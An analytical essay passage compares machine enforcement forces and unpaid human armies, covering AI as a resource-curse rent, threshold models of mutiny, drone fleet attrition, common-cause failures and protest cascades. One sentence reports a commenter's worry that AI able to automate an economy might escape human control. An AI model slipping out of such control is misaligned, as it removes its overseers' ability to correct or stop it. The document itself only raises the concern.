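A price crash alone would ground most of the ruler's force only if the slump were long, his savings small and his machines short-lived. Angola's reserves, for instance, could have paid for 15 years of a machine force costing $2 billion a year in foreign currency (an invented figure), if the government had spent them on nothing else. But food importers and foreign lenders would have wanted the same dollars.

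### Could AI itself become the new oil?

Oil prices crash and oil fields eventually run dry. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that AI could provide rents that don't run out. It takes its name from the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to do worse than others at improving ordinary people's lives. AI able to do most human work would take huge amounts of capital to build, a few companies and states would control it, and those who earned money from it wouldn't need workers. Governments would lose their reason to pay for schools, since educated people would no longer bring in revenue.

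Most states would tax the companies that make and use the AI rather than own it themselves. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine contrast this with Norway, which gets roughly 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia, which gets 75%. They suggest that the curse is taking hold when other countries' revenues start to look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about taxes, and expect one of the main drivers of democracy to weaken if AI produces most of what governments can tax.

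Oil states haven't all treated their people alike, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar rents, a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in power for decades. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain such differences by arguing that rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt.

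*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The paper recommends that governments tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The timing seems sensible, but the tax would also give governments the kind of income the paper warns about.

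Drago and Laine don't think the threat of revolt will protect people from an AI-rich autocrat. A ruler who has made concessions can withdraw them later, AI surveillance could reveal nearly every threat to him, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. Their argument therefore depends heavily on automated enforcement. If the machines fail when the money runs out, the threat of revolt could still push a ruler to make concessions, as it did in Oman.

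The Intelligence Curse accepts that incentives don't determine everything. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and its fund now holds more than $300,000 per person. A later essay in The Intelligence Curse says that culture and institutions change slowly, but argues that material incentives tend to win in the long run. For example, bronze weapons were so scarce that only a small warrior elite could have them. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power then spread out. Drones could concentrate power or spread it, depending on who can afford them.

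Two commenters on the forum LessWrong raised other objections to *The Intelligence Curse*. One didn't believe the standard story of the resource curse at all. The other argued that AI able to automate a whole economy would already be dangerous, and that people might not be able to control it. For a ruler, losing control of the AI would be a more serious problem than the price of its services.

It is also unclear that most rulers would receive the rents from AI. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the companies that sell "sovereign AI" to governments with the foreign companies that ran much of the oil industry before nationalisation, and argues that these AI suppliers gain technological control that challenges the state's own. A dictator without a leading AI company or a chip industry might pay the rents instead. Seizing the data centres would help less than seizing oil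 wells, because the data centres would soon need new chips from abroad.

Even if nobody can run out of AI, its price can fall. A rent is what remains after costs, and competition tends to remove it. If a rival company offers an equally good model for a tenth of the price, the first company's rents may disappear in weeks, along with the taxes on them. A shortage of chips or electricity could keep prices up, but then much of the rent would go to whoever owned those. A ruler who dislikes today's oil price can leave the oil in the ground until the market recovers, but an AI model that nobody wants this year will probably be worth even less next year.

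## Does a machine force fail slowly where a human force fails suddenly?

It is only partly true that a machine force fails slowly where a human force fails suddenly. An oil slump can last for years, and a ruler who runs short of money needs enforcers who will last through it. An unpaid army may look obedient for months and then refuse orders within a day, while machines without spare parts should stop working a few at a time, which would give the ruler longer to find money. But some faults stop every machine at once, and unpaid soldiers often leave gradually.

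### Why an army can defect overnight

The standard explanation of sudden defection comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). The paper studies situations where people look at what others are doing before they choose between two options. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before he joins them. It is low if he has a lot to gain or little fear of punishment. Most of Granovetter's examples are riots, but he also lists strikes, and a mutiny over pay is much like a strike.

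Suppose 100 soldiers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a soldier's threshold is the number of others who must refuse orders before he will. The soldier with threshold 0 refuses first, the soldier with threshold 1 joins him, those two are enough for the soldier with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 refuse. If the soldier with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first soldier would still refuse, but nobody would join him. The average soldier is almost equally willing to mutiny in both groups.

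In general, let *F(x)* be the share of the group whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r(t)* be the share that has joined by time *t*. Then

*r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*

and the mutiny stops growing when *F(r) = r*.

Arrears lower thresholds because an unpaid soldier has less to lose. Suppose that 100 soldiers start with thresholds from 3 to 102, and that each missed payday lowers every threshold by 1. Nobody acts after the first two missed paydays. After the third, the thresholds run from 0 to 99 and the whole unit mutinies. Until then, a ruler who counted the men on duty each morning would have found all 100.

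The average threshold can be misleading too. Granovetter tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When they clustered tightly, only about six people in 100 ended up acting. When their spread (standard deviation) passed about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100, although the average hadn't changed. Paying some units and not others could spread soldiers' thresholds in this way. So a ruler who spent his last cash on half the army might set off a mutiny that equal arrears would not have caused. At still wider spreads, fewer people join because more of them would never act, so paying the favoured half very well might be safer.

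Friendships and chance can each prevent these complete collapses. When Granovetter's simulations gave friends more influence than strangers, the most common result for the 0-to-99 crowd was usually a single rioter. If a large population has thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%, a random group of 100 has a 37% chance of containing nobody willing to go first, and a 14% chance of containing someone willing to go first but nobody willing to go second. In about half of such groups, at most one person acts. But an army has many units, and if ten units were independent random groups, the chance that all ten would stop at one man or none is only about 0.1%.

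Real people also act on impulse. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person a chance of acting too early, holding back or dropping out. At the lower of their two noise levels, someone with a threshold of 2 has a 40% chance of acting when nobody else has. This made the outcome more predictable, because a gap in the thresholds no longer stopped everyone with a higher one. Collective action could also start by accident in groups where nobody was willing to go first, and both effects were stronger in larger groups. If armies behave like this, one with serious arrears will probably mutiny sooner or later, even if nobody means to lead it, but nobody could predict the month.

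### Why the ruler doesn't see it coming

A ruler could prevent a mutiny if he knew his soldiers' thresholds, but they have good reason to hide them. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that people who dislike their government pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak. In his model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of pretending. As the opposition grows, taking its side becomes safer, and the people who most dislike the government switch first, which encourages others to switch.

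Kuran's best evidence is how few people expected the Iranian revolution. A CIA study in September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left, found his position very secure. Khomeini told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

Kuran mainly explains the public's behaviour, but soldiers have even more reason to hide their feelings, since a commander can punish them for complaining. A ruler who asks his officers whether the troops are loyal will learn very little. He also can't predict a mutiny from late wages alone, even though they look like an obvious warning afterwards. Russia's army went unpaid for long periods in the 1990s without overthrowing anyone.

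Mutinies also usually do not remove the ruler. *Mutiny in Africa, 1950-2018* (Schiel, Powell and Faulkner, 2022) counts 159 mutinies, few of which turned into coups. In one that did, about 50 soldiers in Ivory Coast protested in December 1999 over unpaid bonuses from a peacekeeping mission. Talks failed, and the protest became a coup against the president. Schiel and colleagues also find that coups are more likely after a mutiny, although the same grievances may cause both.

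### How a fleet without parts runs down

A drone doesn't wait to see what other drones do before its motor fails. Suppose a ruler has *N* machines, a share *r* of them fails each month, and he has parts for *S* repairs. At first his mechanics repair everything that breaks, so the force stays at full strength for

*S / (r N)*

months. When the parts run out, the number still working *t* months later is

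*N e^(−rt)*

In an invented example, a ruler has 1,000 machines, 5% of them fail each month, and the supply of parts ends with enough in stock for 300 repairs. At first 50 machines fail each month, so the stock lasts six months. The fleet then shrinks, falling to 500 about 20 months after the supply ended and to 400 after about 24 months.

Cannibalisation slows the decline. If each dead machine supplies the part to repair one other, mechanics can repair half the machines that fail, and the fleet loses 2.5% a month instead of 5%. The table compares the two cases.

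| Months after supply ends | Working machines, no stripping | Working machines, one repair from each dead machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 741 | 861 |
| 24 | 407 | 638 |
| 36 | 223 | 472 |
| 48 | 122 | 350 |

A constant failure rate is a simplification. Old machines tend to fail more often, and a ruler facing an uprising would fly his drones harder. If the failure rate were double from the start, the spare parts would run out in three months and the fleet would halve in the next seven. Real fleets can also last far longer than this one. If the available estimates are right, Iran's working F-14s fell from 30 in 1980 to about 10 in early 2026, an average loss of about 2.4% a year, though smugglers kept bringing in parts.

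### Time and warning

The time a ruler gains depends on how many machines he can spare. If he needs only 400 of his 1,000 machines to keep control, he has two years to find money, or about three and a half if his mechanics strip broken machines for parts. If he needs 900, he has about eight months. Some soldiers wait that long for their pay, so a machine force with few spares may not outlast a human one.

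Early warning is a clearer advantage. If the ruler knows in the first month that his spare parts will run out in the sixth, he can fly fewer patrols, sell gold or look for a smuggler. But he needs accurate reports, and a commander who wants to keep his job may count a drone stripped for parts as working, much as Russian regiments overstated their pilots' readiness in the 1990s.

A slow decline may also be easier to ignore. Mutineers make demands and the ruler has to answer them, whereas losing another 5% of his drones doesn't force him to act. He might put off an unpopular tax or a deal with his creditors for two years, until 400 drones are left.

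The ruler's opponents also lose the public sign of his weakness that a mutiny provides. The Monkey Cage's *Events in Ivory Coast last week were a textbook case of mutiny* (2017), by Maggie Dwyer, describes how African mutineers typically seize road junctions and airports, take hostages and talk to the media, because they want people to know their grievances. Other units then often join in.

News like this can change which side officers expect to win. Most of the officers Naunihal Singh interviewed for *Seizing Power* cared more about that than about their own politics, according to a review in War on the Rocks. *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* uses a simple model to make a similar argument about orders to repress. When dissent is already strong, the ruler's agents disobey if they expect other agents to disobey, and a ruler who foresees this is less likely to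 give the order.

A fleet that shrinks from 1,000 drones to 741 doesn't give that kind of signal. Drones fail in different places on different days, and people in one district can't tell whether a missing patrol means a broken motor or a change of route. An opposition leader would struggle to choose a day to call people into the streets.

### Getting the force back

Back pay can end a mutiny quickly. In January 2017 the Ivorian government promised the mutineers 12 million CFA francs each, about €18,000. It paid 5 million but failed to pay the rest in May, because a fall in the cocoa price had strained its finances despite several years of fast growth. After a group of mutineers apologised on television and said they would drop the claim, others revolted. DW's *Ivory Coast rebel troops end mutiny* (2017) reports that about 8,400 soldiers had started the revolt. It ended after four days, when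 the government offered the rest of the money, 5 million francs at once and 2 million at the end of the following month. A spokesman for the mutineers said some of them had already received their money.

Schiel and colleagues estimate that the whole settlement cost $150 to $160 million, or roughly $19,000 per soldier, in a country where average income was about $1,400. A ruler in a deep fiscal crisis might not be able to raise that much, and without it a quick recovery would be impossible.

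The effect may not last either. Schiel and colleagues record another mutiny over unpaid bonuses in December 2017. Dwyer counts ten earlier mutinies by Ivorian soldiers between 1990 and 2014. She argues that leaders find it easier to pay soldiers than to deal with the distrust behind the revolts. Mutineers she interviewed in West Africa often suspected that senior officers had stolen their pay, and one late bonus doesn't remove that suspicion.

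Some governments decide they can't take the mutineers back. After a pay strike in Tanganyika (now part of Tanzania) came close to a coup in the 1960s, the government court-martialled the mutineers and called on the ruling party's youth league to build a new army, according to *A Coup Inventory*. Replacing an army takes far longer than handing out back pay, and the ruler needs somebody else to protect him in the meantime.

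How fast a machine force recovers depends on what is wrong with it. Suppose the ruler has money again when 400 of his 1,000 drones still work, and his mechanics can do 100 extra repairs a month (invented figures again). If each of the 600 broken drones lacks one part, the fleet is back to full strength in six months. If the mechanics have also taken a good part from each to keep another drone flying, they have 1,200 repairs to do and need a year. Cannibalisation therefore keeps more drones flying during the crisis but makes the recovery longer.

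If the frames have worn out, the ruler needs 600 new drones. At 20 a month, that takes two and a half years. He may also have to wait for factories to recover, as Russia did after the 1990s.

A worn fleet of drones is at least unlikely to break down again for the same reason once a ruler keeps it supplied with parts. He would have to wonder whether soldiers who had pointed their guns at his defence minister still resented him, a risk that repaired drones don't pose.

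### When the machines stop together

The slow decline depends on machines failing independently. With 1,000 machines and a 5% monthly failure rate, between 36 and 64 would then fail in nearly every month, and a month with 200 failures would practically never happen.

A machine force can also fail suddenly, through a common-cause failure such as a blackout. Suppose the fleet also has a 1% chance each month of losing all its machines at once. The expected loss in the first month rises only from 50 machines to about 60, so someone who looked at average reliability might hardly notice the difference. But the chance of at least one complete shutdown is about 21% over the 24 months that the fleet would otherwise take to fall to 400 machines.

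The cause of a sudden failure could be a lost link, as when SpaceX cut off unauthorised Starlink terminals in Ukraine. It could also be an expired software licence or a faulty update that reaches every machine overnight. Another possible cause is the loss of a cryptographic key, the secret code that lets machines recognise genuine orders. If the only administrator who can use the key disappears, the drones may reject every order even though they still work.

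A fiscal crisis makes some of these failures more likely. An unpaid supplier may let the licence lapse, and a ruler who has cut his technical staff has fewer people to test an update before release. The 1% chance in the example would probably rise as the ruler fell further behind on his bills.

A lapsed software licence is similar to a mutiny over pay. The whole force stops at once, everybody soon knows, and a payment can bring it back within hours. But soldiers accept local money, which a foreign software company probably won't. The ruler may also have known the licence's expiry date for years, so he can prepare for it in a way he can't for a faulty update.

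A lost key may be slower to fix, because technicians might have to reset each machine by hand. At ten minutes a machine, resetting 1,000 drones would take one technician about 167 hours, or ten technicians about two working days. That delay would be disastrous during a march on the palace, though only a nuisance in a quiet month. A stolen key is worse, since the thief may be able to command the drones.

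A ruler could split his fleet into two halves that share no software, links or keys. Suppose each half has an independent 1% chance of stopping each month and recovers within the month. Over two years, the chance that both stop in the same month falls to about 0.2%, while the chance that at least one stops rises to about 38%. Most rulers would accept that trade, because half a fleet is usually enough to guard a capital.

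Splitting the fleet costs money, however, and if the halves are different models, mechanics can't swap parts between them. A fleet of 1,000 identical drones wears down more slowly and is cheaper to repair, but one fault can stop all of them. A ruler could keep some of the savings on repairs and get some protection against a shared fault by running different software on the same hardware, if he could afford two teams of programmers.

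### When soldiers drift away

Human forces can shrink as gradually as machine fleets, because each unpaid man can take a second job or go home on his own. If 2% of the remaining men left for good each month, 62% of the force would remain after two years, compared with 41% of the hypothetical drone fleet without stripping.

Lists of mutinies miss this kind of decline. Schiel and colleagues leave out desertion because a deserter no longer wants anything from the army, while a mutineer wants better treatment. In one case they mention, from Chad in 2005, dozens of soldiers left their posts to join rebels, and another dataset had called it a mutiny. They also leave out the police. Newspapers report soldiers who block an airport but have little reason to report a constable who skips the night shift. So the historical record probably makes human forces look more prone to sudden failure than they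 are.

Desertion can protect the ruler from a mutiny. In Granovetter's example, if the soldier with threshold 0 goes home before he has defied anyone, none of the remaining 99 will act first. The angriest soldiers often have the strongest reasons to leave, so a ruler who quietly lets them go may end up with a smaller but calmer army. But if the others take each desertion as a sign that another man has turned against the ruler, desertion spreads the way a mutiny does and can empty a barracks overnight.

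Whether unpaid soldiers mutiny or drift away probably depends on how easily they can leave and whether they live close together. Men in a remote barracks share a grievance, know each other and have an armoury nearby. Traffic police who live at home have little opportunity to organise a mutiny.

### A sudden uprising against a slowly failing force

The public can also move suddenly, even if a machine force fails slowly. Leduc (2026) models a protest that activists join one by one while a government chooses when to repress it. As the crowd grows, each person's risk of punishment falls, and beyond a certain size the threat no longer deters anyone. The government can therefore wait while the crowd is small, but must act before it reaches that size.

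As a drone fleet wears out, the crowd needed to make protest acceptably safe gets smaller. Suppose each drone helps the police catch ten people in an evening, and people will march if their risk of arrest is 10% or less (these figures are invented). With 1,000 drones, the police can catch 10,000 people, so people will march if the crowd is at least 100,000. With 400 drones, a crowd of 40,000 is enough. Worn-out drones lower protesters' thresholds much as unpaid wages lower soldiers' thresholds.

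Fear of the fleet as it was last year might still keep protesters at home until one demonstration goes unpunished, and then tens of thousands may reconsider in the same week. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) tested Kuran's theory with computer simulations and describes such political cascades as rare, so the ruler may still avoid one. He would do best to fly his remaining drones over the busiest squares and hide the broken ones.

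Hiding the decline can backfire. In Leduc's model, when activists can't see the size of a protest clearly, the government may delay repression to keep them uncertain, until the crowd is too large to deter. A ruler with 400 drones has a similar reason to hesitate, because using them would reveal how few he has.

A ruler whose machines obey every order can still face a sudden uprising. Slantchev and Matush (2019), in *The Authoritarian Wager*, ask why even rulers with reliable security forces sometimes stop preventing protests and let the conflict begin. But a ruler who has 400 working drones when the uprising starts is still better off than one whose whole army has just joined the protesters.

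### What makes the failure slow or sudden

A force fails suddenly when one member's failure makes others more likely to fail, as with soldiers in a barracks who watch each other, or when all its members depend on the same thing, as with drones on one licence. It fails slowly when its members stop for separate reasons, such as constables needing to feed their families or drones' motors wearing out.

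Automated enforcement that still needs people can fail suddenly or slowly. If the operators walked out, all 1,000 drones would be grounded within a day. If only the mechanics walked out, the parts for 300 repairs would go unused, and the fleet would start to shrink immediately instead of six months later.

The precautions that keep a machine force's decline slow, such as stocks of parts and his own software, cost a ruler money before the crisis. If he had saved that money instead, he could have kept paying human soldiers for a while too.
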